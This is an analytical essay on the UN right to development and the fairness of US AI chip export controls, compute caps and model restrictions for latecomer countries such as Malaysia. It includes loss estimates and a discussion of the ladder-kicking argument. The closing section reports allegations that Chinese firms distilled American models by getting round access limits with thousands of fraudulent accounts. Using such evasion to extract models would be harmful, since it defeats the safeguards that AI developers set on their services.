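# The right to development and the fairness of AI restrictions to latecomer nations

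## What AI restrictions are and what the right to development claims

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules by which a state or group of states limits who may buy AI chips, train models or use finished systems. Governments usually write them to address a rival or a danger, but the rules also bind latecomers, which are countries that lack the chips, firms or skills to train leading models when a restriction takes effect. The right to development, which the United Nations General Assembly declared in 1986, is the right of every person and all peoples to take part in development and benefit from it. Latecomers can invoke this right when a country with advanced AI limits others' access to the technology, but lawyers and governments disagree about how strong that claim is.

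Malaysia is in such a dispute. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Twelve days later the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would accept one American condition, that chips American firms produce in Malaysia may go only to the United States. He would not accept the same condition for firms from China or anywhere else. He said he accepted the condition for American firms because Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants its semiconductor industry to advance, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

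The US government says it is worried that chips, or the use of them, leak to China through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control office, presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from evading existing controls by using chips remotely, though its statement names no country (BIS, 2026). Some evidence supports the worry. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

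Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its officials also have to enforce a rule that the US wrote. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked the US for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because local authorities have no proper records of the customers.

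### Compute, training and use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a program combines with a user's input to produce text, images or decisions. To train a model, the developer runs data through it, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model computes an answer without changing the weights.

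Both jobs need computing power, or compute, and both can use the same specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Analysts add up chips of different strength by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

The size of a training run is its total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

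An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of their peak for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer with half the chips can reach the same total in twice the time, so a limit on chips slows training without strictly capping it. A finished model needs only a tiny fraction of that computation to produce a single answer, but a service with millions of users can occupy many chips. A government that withholds chips to prevent training therefore also withholds the chips needed to run models, including harmless ones.

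### Three kinds of restriction

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can leave the country or pass from one foreign holder to another. The United States has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly targeting China. It doesn't need anyone else's consent, even for controls that apply abroad. The November 2026 rule, for example, covers data centres anywhere in the world that use controlled American chips to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

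A compute cap limits either the chips a country may hold or the FLOP a training run may use. No international agreement imposes one. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers who meet those duties may exceed that figure, so it is a threshold rather than a cap. A cap on training treats everyone alike on paper, but a country whose firms trained their best models before it took effect would still have those models unless the terms also covered them.

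The remaining kind of restriction applies to the model itself. A developer can keep the weights secret and offer the model over the internet, which lets it turn away customers or whole countries. Or it can publish the weights, and anyone can then download and run this open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Governments can regulate either choice. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control, alongside chips. Countries and companies would receive the most advanced American models, and the large chip clusters needed to train them, if they accepted safety and security terms, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most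 of the framework, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. The same report puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, but this overstates its position because many of those chips are weaker models.

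Smuggled chips make up a larger share of China's compute than of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's compute, but only about 4% of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Ownership of AI chips matters as well as their location, because a chip's owner may be based on another continent. An American company such as Microsoft, for example, may own the chips counted as Malaysia's because they are in a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Training compute is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly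 all the estimated compute behind frontier models as of August 2026, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models.

### Latecomers with different things to lose

Some middle-income countries host much of the AI industry but own little of it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and distinguish the country where an activity takes place from the country where the firm has its headquarters. Vietnam hosts four recorded positions, including chip assembly and testing, while Vietnamese firms account for one. Switzerland shows the reverse pattern, hosting one position while Swiss firms account for nine. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link gives a government control. For a hosting country, a chip licence puts investment at risk immediately and may shift business to foreign firms.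 The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption could favour American cloud firms over other operators in Thailand.

A large state such as India has different worries because its firms already train models, though not the leading ones. More expensive chips would slow these firms, and a cap on training could keep them from catching up with the leaders while it lasted. China doesn't fit the label "latecomer" well because it has many AI firms and skilled workers and is short mainly of the best chips.

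Neither measure may affect a least-developed country (the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies), because it has no large data centres or training runs. A ban on open-weight models, or a company's refusal to serve its territory, would affect it by removing tools that a clinic or school could otherwise use. Even unhindered access may do little for such a country, so a revision of the restrictions that satisfied Malaysia could leave the Democratic Republic of the Congo no better off. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argued in Geneva in July 2026 that access without the capability to use AI is not inclusion. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists energy, finance, skills and connectivity among the gaps.

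### The 1986 Declaration and the draft covenant

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and eight states abstained, including Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom.

Article 1 entitles "every human person and all peoples" to participate in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The text mainly gives states duties, although Article 2 also gives them a right to make national development policies, provided these aim at the well-being of the whole population. Article 3 gives states the primary responsibility for creating national and international conditions in which people can realise the right, and a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. Under Article 4, international cooperation is essential in providing developing countries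 with "appropriate means and facilities" to complement their own efforts.

Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, trace this thinking to the premise that societies start from unequal positions. Climate law has a similar principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but bear it to different degrees.

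A General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, and supporters of the right to development have spent years trying to secure one. In July 2023 Zamir Akram of Pakistan, chair of the UN working group on the right, submitted a full text, *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023). The Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly for negotiation. According to the Third World Network (TWN), the Assembly's human-rights committee adopted a resolution taking note of that step on 13 November 2024, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions. The vote was not on the covenant itself, but opposition was much broader than in 1986.

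Governments were negotiating a covenant in New York by 2025, according to *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) by Bonny Ibhawoh, chair of the UN's expert body on the right. Tadeg (2025), in *The prospect of an international binding treaty on the right to development*, thought the UN was closer than ever to adopting it. At the General Assembly's commemoration in September 2026, leaders warned that the right had achieved less than promised, as Bafana (2026) reports in *Forty Years of the 'Right to Development'*. No covenant was in force by the anniversary itself on 4 December.

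### Objections to the right

The plainest objection to the right is that the Declaration is not legally binding. Kriebitz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the right, accept that its standing has been more contested than that of cultural rights. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, replies that the draft would turn the right into legal obligations on states, though much of the draft's language remains abstract and aspirational. Mussi also argues that the draft's general and specific obligations make it more than the political manifesto some critics see.

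States have adopted treaties after earlier UN declarations on racial discrimination, women, torture, children and enforced disappearance. The slowest of these, on children, took thirty years, from 1959 to 1989, while the right to development still has no treaty after forty. A treaty would also bind only the states that ratify it, and the United States, whose chip controls matter most, cast the only vote against the declaration in 1986. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights already makes the right to development binding law, but it binds only African governments.

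Critics also complain that nobody can tell who owes what to whom. A UN task force addressed this in 2010 by distinguishing three roles of the state: serving its own population, making policies that affect people abroad, and acting with other states in international bodies. An export control plainly belongs to the second role, so the state that wrote the rule must answer for it. The complaint still applies when a country claims help. If Chad needs computing power, the Declaration does not settle whether the United States, China, Nvidia or the World Bank should provide it.

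Some also fear that governments will invoke national development to justify postponing their own citizens' liberties. In a debate that Global Policy Forum recorded, one delegation objected that the UN resolution implied a hierarchy of human rights. It insisted that a state's human-rights obligations apply whatever its level of development, and it opposed a new binding treaty. Defenders can point to the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights, which reaffirmed the right and declared that lack of development does not excuse abridging other rights. They can also cite the case of the Endorois, a Kenyan community whom the government evicted to make a game reserve. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated their right to development. People can therefore use the right against their own state where a body exists to hear them. The Declaration created no such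 body, and a government that wants chips for surveillance can still describe the purchase as development.

### What the right can support

The right to development best supports a demand that states justify their AI restrictions. If states should cooperate to remove obstacles to development, a state that creates a new one has a duty to explain to the people it holds back what the restriction prevents, why a milder one would not work, and why they should bear the burden. This demand is much weaker than a veto. Article 7 of the Declaration calls on states to promote international peace and security, and a restriction that prevented a catastrophe would protect development in poor countries as well as rich ones.

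The right also supports a claim to assistance under Article 4, and that claim is more pressing when the restricting state has itself closed off a route to development. The right does not specify how much assistance to give or what form it should take.

A claim to any particular technology is much more doubtful. "Appropriate means and facilities" could be chips, cheap use of someone else's model, or a reliable electricity supply. In a United Nations discussion of the draft covenant, one speaker called for technology transfer "without restrictive conditions", and the South Centre wants transfer of AI technology to be mandatory. These are negotiating positions, not existing law. A latecomer might do better to invoke the right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is a treaty, though the United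 States signed it but never ratified it. But that right is to benefits, and people can enjoy many of the benefits of AI without their country owning a training cluster.

To claim more than this, a latecomer must also argue that AI is becoming so general an input to production, research and administration that a country without its own AI capability cannot direct its own development. The South Centre comes close to this view when it warns of lasting dependence on foreign AI. If this is true, Article 1 would require more, because the right covers participating in development and contributing to it as well as enjoying the results. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between training a model, adapting one and using one.

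Anyone judging or drafting an AI restriction should start with what latecomers would lose, since the justification has to match that loss. They should then consider the ladder argument, the charge that leaders are denying others the means by which they themselves rose, and test whether the security reason is real or a cover for protectionism. If the restriction is justified on both counts, its drafters must decide what the current leaders may keep and whether they owe fairness to nations or to individuals. Those answers affect how to divide a limited amount of compute or risk, and how far duties and deadlines should differ between countries. All of this has to be settled before anyone can say who should pay compensation and how much, whether latecomers should receive money, computing power or models, and on what terms of access. Consent comes last because governments can agree only to an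 arrangement that has been spelled out, including who decides, what the leaders promise and when the limits end.

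## Working out what a restriction takes from latecomers

A latecomer's loss is the difference between what it has under a restriction and what it would have had without one. To work it out, start with the text of the rule: what it limits, at what threshold, for whom and with which exemptions. Then estimate the counterfactual, meaning what the country would have obtained if the rule did not exist. For a cap on chips:

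loss = chips the country would have obtained without the cap − chips it can obtain under the cap

If the country would have stayed below the cap anyway, the loss is zero. The number of chips it would have without the cap depends on its money, electricity and customers as well as its ambition, but not on how many chips the United States owns. Malaysia would have far fewer chips than the United States even without export controls, and a chip rule doesn't cause that part of the gap.

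### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted every country into three tiers. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), the United States and eighteen close allies could obtain chips without a licence, while 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries, including most of the developing world, were in the middle tier. Each was capped at about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, but its government could double the cap by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards.

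The rule also had exemptions. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and large American cloud companies could qualify to build abroad outside the cap.

The cap's effect on a middle-tier country depends on how many chips its firms would have bought without it. The cap allowed 50,000 H100s, which would cost $1.5 billion at an illustrative $30,000 each and draw about 35 megawatts at full load, before cooling and other equipment. A country whose firms would have bought 3,000 chips by the end of 2027 would have lost nothing, while one whose firms would have bought 200,000 would have lost 150,000. Signing the agreement would have reduced that loss to 100,000, but the government would have given up some control over its own trade policy.

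Malaysia was probably one of the big buyers. A tenth of its nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 would buy about 330,000 chips at that price, although American firms could have brought in some of those outside the cap. Chad was almost certainly not a big buyer. Treating every middle-tier country as a victim of the cap would therefore attribute large losses to countries that had none.

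Völkerrechtsblog also objects that one state ranked all the others and that those in the middle tier had no forum to contest their rank. This objection does apply to Chad. It concerns unequal status, so it would hold even if no country got fewer chips because of the cap.

A cap can do some damage before a country reaches it. An investor planning a site for 40,000 chips has to worry that other buyers will use up the allowance first. The estimate should therefore cover demand over the whole period and include projects that investors abandoned because they expected to hit the limit.

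Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS abandoned the rule that month without ever enforcing it. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, though some accounts, including Völkerrechtsblog's, treat the May decision as the formal rescission. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. Because the cap never stopped a shipment, any loss from those eighteen months came from that uncertainty.

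### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule has no national cap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the licences for Malaysia and the other four countries by citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and allows the Secretary of Commerce to add more countries. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter reports the transaction.

The rule's worldwide control on data centres requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The control does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

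The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS has reduced the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. A Malaysian start-up could find it harder to get its design manufactured in Taiwan, even if it has no interest in buying Nvidia chips. This could be a serious setback for a country trying to move from assembling chips to designing them.

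"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The Diffusion Rule offers a check on this rating. Its cap of 790 million TPP comes to about 50,000 H100s. Reaching the threshold takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

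At $30,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $23 million. Running at 40% of their peak for 100 days, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for extra obligations. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the 758-chip threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. But it counts only the compute that goes to Chinese customers, so a centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese customers stays below it, unless it belongs to a linked group of data centres whose combined total exceeds it. The threshold doesn't affect the licences for the five countries, so a university in Kuala Lumpur may need a licence for a handful of chips.

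### How the five countries responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments rejected the rule outright. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to evade other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was also reviewing the rule and asked its industry about the likely effect on investment. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and would scrutinise data centres more closely, because it did not want to become a hub for sending American chips on to China.

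Malaysia, which had more at stake, asked Washington how the licences would work and what data centres could still offer third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). About two weeks later, Anwar objected to limits on non-American investors.

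In Brazil, the immediate question was why the country was on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) finds no explanation specific to Brazil in the rule and suggests the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

These responses are weak evidence of how much each country loses, because governments that depend on American investment have reason to sound cooperative and those hoping for concessions have reason to exaggerate their losses.

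### Choosing the baseline

The fair comparison for the November rule is with what companies could do on 18 November 2026. The rule looks mild beside the Diffusion Rule, which put a cap on most of the world, but no country was subject to the Diffusion Rule at that time.

BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian-owned data centre could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese AI company. But BIS already required a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for those licences, but let genuine operators go on using chips they already had.

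The estimate shouldn't count the end of the trade in smuggled chips as a loss, because Malaysia has no good claim to that income. It should count the disappearance of the business of renting out lawfully bought chips, which was legitimate. Earlier remote-access deployments are a disputed case, because the November rule makes assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

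Chinese demand for rented chips would also have changed. It depends partly on what Chinese companies can buy at home, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that by moving some chip sales to China to case-by-case review.

With this baseline, the rule affects different users in Malaysia very differently:

| User in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
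|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Could buy chips without a licence | Still can, with reporting, but needs a licence to supply significant compute to Chinese firms |
| Malaysian data centre with local customers | Could buy chips without a licence | Needs a licence |
| Malaysian data centre with large Chinese customers | Could buy chips without a licence | Needs a licence for the country and for the use |
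| Chinese-owned data centre | Needed a licence | Needs a licence, and its main customers may trigger the data-centre control |
| Hospital or start-up renting compute | Could rent from any of these | Still can, perhaps at a different price |

### What stays open

The hospital and the start-up lose least. They can rent chips from an American cloud company, possibly in a nearby data centre, and the rule puts no new limit on their use of finished models over the internet. They might even gain for a while if data centres that lose Chinese customers cut prices to fill the spare capacity. In the longer run, having fewer independent suppliers could raise prices. Cloud services are also a poor substitute when an organisation cannot let a foreign company hold its data, or when a government wants a supply that the US government cannot cut off.

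Open-weight models also remain available, because neither rule restricted them. Small ones run on ordinary computers, so a school can use one without advanced chips. Larger ones need advanced chips to serve many people, and downloading a model does not give a country the means to train its own.

Chinese chips are a weaker alternative for now. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55% to 75% below the H100. On raw performance, a buyer would need between 2.2 and 4 of them to replace one H100, and would also have to power them, connect them and adapt its software. There may be few to export, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips and compete with phone and car chipmakers for limited factory capacity. Buyers also face a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

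The value of a substitute depends on what the country was trying to do. A Malaysian bank that wants a chatbot has several good substitutes, but a Malaysian company that wants to own a training cluster has few. A data-centre operator that built its business around Chinese tenants needs different tenants.

### Estimating Malaysia's loss

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand are at risk. No public data show who uses the region's data centres, but Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, with an upper bound of 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. For Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%.

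If 45% of the new investment also depended on China, about RM56 billion would be exposed. Most of that would probably not be a loss to Malaysians. Some projects will find other tenants, and much of the money in any data centre goes straight abroad to pay for chips. Suppose that half of the exposed projects go ahead anyway, and that a quarter of the spending on the rest would have stayed in Malaysia as wages, taxes and payments to local suppliers. The loss is then:

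RM56 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 = RM7 billion

Those last two shares are only illustrations, and better evidence could make the result much higher or lower. Still, the calculation shows that a headline investment figure can differ greatly from what the country loses. The calculation leaves out future profits and skills, which could make the true loss larger.

Foreign owners would bear much of the lost profit. Garcia Herrero finds that American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators, while two operators tied to China through ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hold 35% of the top ten's capacity. The region's banks are more exposed than these ownership figures suggest, because they provided 31% of the syndicated loans for its data centres, a market that has raised $48 billion since 2023. If borrowers default, local banks and their shareholders will bear part of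 the loss.

Timing makes it hard to know how much to blame on the rule. According to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, but that was on 13 November, three days before BIS issued the rule. If lenders held back because they expected new controls, the stalled deals belong in the estimate. But the smuggling investigations may have frightened them instead, and then many of the deals would have stalled anyway.

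The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This total includes business that was only postponed, and the data-centre control applies worldwide, so the figure does not measure the five countries' loss.

### The cost of waiting for a licence

A defender of the rule can fairly say that a licence requirement is milder than a cap, because it sets no maximum quantity and BIS reviews data-centre applications case by case. If BIS approves nearly all of them, the five countries might seem to have lost almost nothing.

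That conclusion ignores what happens before the approval. Take a Malaysian operator with 1,000 H100s on order and a customer ready to pay $2 per chip per hour. A 90-day wait costs:

1,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $4.3 million

This is about 14% of what the chips cost at $30,000 each, and the operator bears it even if approval is certain. The operator recovers some of the income later, because the chips also start their working life later, but by then newer chips may have pushed rents down. The operator may also be paying interest on an empty building. Its American competitor next door doesn't have to wait, so the customer may go there instead.

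An approval rate also leaves out everyone who never applied. Small buyers may decide that the paperwork is not worth it, and suppliers may stop selling until they understand the rule. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. While it lasts, it affects the buyers whose orders it stops much as a ban would, even though BIS has not refused them anything.

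A full estimate of a licence system's cost therefore has four parts: the value of refused projects, the cost of delay to approved ones, the cost of compliance, and the value of projects that people abandoned or never proposed. The last is the hardest to measure and may be the largest. Investors don't yet know the final terms, since BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027. They also have to consider that, under the rule, Washington could impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

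Better evidence should arrive within months. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental rates, Malaysia's server imports, licence approvals, cancelled leases, and whether large American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. An analyst could also compare Malaysia with a nearby country where the new licence requirement does not apply, such as the Philippines. However, a project that moves from Johor to the Philippines would count twice in the gap between the two countries, as a real loss for Malaysia and a gain for the Philippines, even though latecomers as a group still have the data centre.

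## Testing the claim that leaders are kicking away the ladder

Knowing what a country loses does not settle whether the loss is unfair. Critics often charge that today's leading countries got ahead by certain means and now deny those means to the countries behind them. Economists argued over this charge for well over a century, mostly about tariffs, before anyone applied it to AI.

### The argument about tariffs

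The ladder argument gets its name from *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), by the German economist Friedrich List. Britain had built its industry behind tariffs and shipping laws, and was then urging free trade on countries whose factories could not yet compete. List compared this to a climber who reaches the top and "kicks away the ladder". He thought Britain's rise had helped the whole world, and objected only to Britain blocking the same path for others.

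In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) applied the charge to modern rich countries, which press poor ones to adopt free trade and strong patent laws. According to Chang's figures in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Foreign Policy In Focus), Britain's average tariff on manufactured imports was 45–55% in 1820, two generations into its Industrial Revolution, and zero by 1875. The American tariff was still 48% in 1931 and fell to 14% by 1950, when American industry had no serious rival.

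Chang also describes how today's rich countries copied foreign technology. The French state recruited British workers and encouraged industrial espionage, and Sweden also sponsored spies. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, which let its chemical firms use German ideas without paying. Countries that took the lead in technology then tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving. Chang calls them "poachers turned gamekeepers" in a passage that Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* quotes.

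The trade historian Douglas Irwin (2004), in a review of Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, replies that high tariffs and strong growth can occur together without one causing the other. Besides high tariffs, the United States had high literacy, widely distributed land, stable government and a huge internal market. It overtook Britain largely by raising productivity in services, which tariffs did not protect. Irwin adds that Chang studied only countries that succeeded, without checking whether those that failed had used the same policies. Many poor countries protected their industries in the 1950s and 1960s with disappointing results, and Irwin argues that trade rules still leave poor countries considerable room for such protection.

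List had already met a version of this reply from the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who accepted that nations had grown rich under tariffs but thought they had done so in spite of them. List complained that Say offered no proof. Newer evidence is mixed. Klein and Meissner (2024) find in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* that American tariffs in the late nineteenth century may have lowered labour productivity by sheltering small, inefficient firms. But France and Belgium, which the Napoleonic Wars had cut off from British competition, still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries that had stayed open to British trade.

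Chang's own cases are mixed too. Sweden and France both raised industrial tariffs from 1892. Sweden then grew faster than almost any other industrial economy, while France gained little, which Chang attributes to its lack of a coherent industrial strategy. If he is right, the strategy was at least as important as the tariff.

List accused Britain of pressing other countries to open their markets, whereas AI export controls stop countries from buying. The closer precedent is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Jeremy (2012), in *Damming the Flood*, finds that this policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce between 1780 and 1843.

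### Four premises

The ladder argument combines a complaint about harm with a complaint about a double standard, and they need different evidence:

| Premise | Needed to show harm? | Needed to show a double standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders rose by this means | No | Yes |
| The restriction denies it to others | Yes | Yes |
| The means works for latecomers | Yes | No |
| No equally good route remains | Yes | No |

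A restriction can do harm without involving a double standard, and the reverse is also possible. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Mothers and babies died as a result, but there was no double standard, because the family had not relied on anyone else's forceps to invent its own. Now suppose tariffs did nothing for growth, which is a stronger claim than Irwin makes. A rich country that forbade them after using them itself would be a hypocrite, but it would not have harmed poor countries.

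The full charge of ladder-kicking holds only if all four premises are true. Even then, a leader can answer that circumstances have changed. A country that grew rich by dumping factory waste in rivers may reasonably ask others not to, now that the harm is well known. With AI, the supposed change is that the technology has become dangerous, so a leader who gives this answer has to show that the danger is real.

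### Buying chips at scale

American companies did rise by buying chips in enormous numbers, many of them made in Taiwan, without having to convince a foreign government that they could be trusted with them. Access to chips also has a much clearer causal link to success than tariffs do, because a developer cannot train a leading model without a great deal of compute.

But Irwin's caution about other advantages also applies here. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that high-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, account for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding. A country that got the chips but lacked the capital, engineers and electricity would not achieve the same result.

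Whether the restriction denies latecomers the means to catch up depends on the country. Chinese firms cannot freely buy the best American chips. Malaysian firms face only delay and uncertainty for now, but that would change if the US repeatedly refused them licences.

The British machinery bans failed partly because latecomers smuggled machines and hired away the workers who understood them. Smuggling has brought China a good share of its compute too, but a smuggled chip is less useful for catching up than a smuggled spinning machine was. A good mechanic could take the machine apart and build copies, while copying an advanced chip requires a multibillion-dollar factory and equipment that is also under export control.

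Restrictions can also push a country to build its own industry. List argued that Britain's refusal to import American grain and timber drove Americans to manufacture the goods they had been buying from Britain. China's investment in its own chips follows the same pattern. Thailand has no comparable industry, so the same restriction could simply leave it worse off.

Latecomers have other suppliers. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries of the Global South new choices. One of these suppliers may be good enough for a bank or ministry that wants to run a model, but the gap in chip quality is still a serious obstacle for a company that wants to train a leading one.

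### Training a leading model

Leading developers rose by training their own models, and no government capped the size of their training runs. No international rule denies latecomers the same freedom today, but a compute cap would. If the cap let existing leaders keep models larger than anyone else could train under it, it would fit List's description better than a chip licence does.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, made a similar point in Paris in February 2025. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) quotes him as saying that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". Vance was attacking regulation of the industry, but his reasoning applies equally when the incumbents are countries.

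The claim's weak premise is that the means leaders used would also work for latecomers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) separates adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models. Few economies can build frontier models. Fitzgerald (2026), in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, reports that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are moving in that direction, and India's firms already train models below the frontier. A cap would deny these countries a real prospect of reaching the frontier, while Chad would lose nothing for the foreseeable future.

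### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains abilities that would otherwise have taken its developer more compute, data and experiments to produce.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In the advisory, the agencies also said that the companies got round access limits in multiple ways, that this violated the American developers' terms of use,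 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier said Chinese laboratories generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

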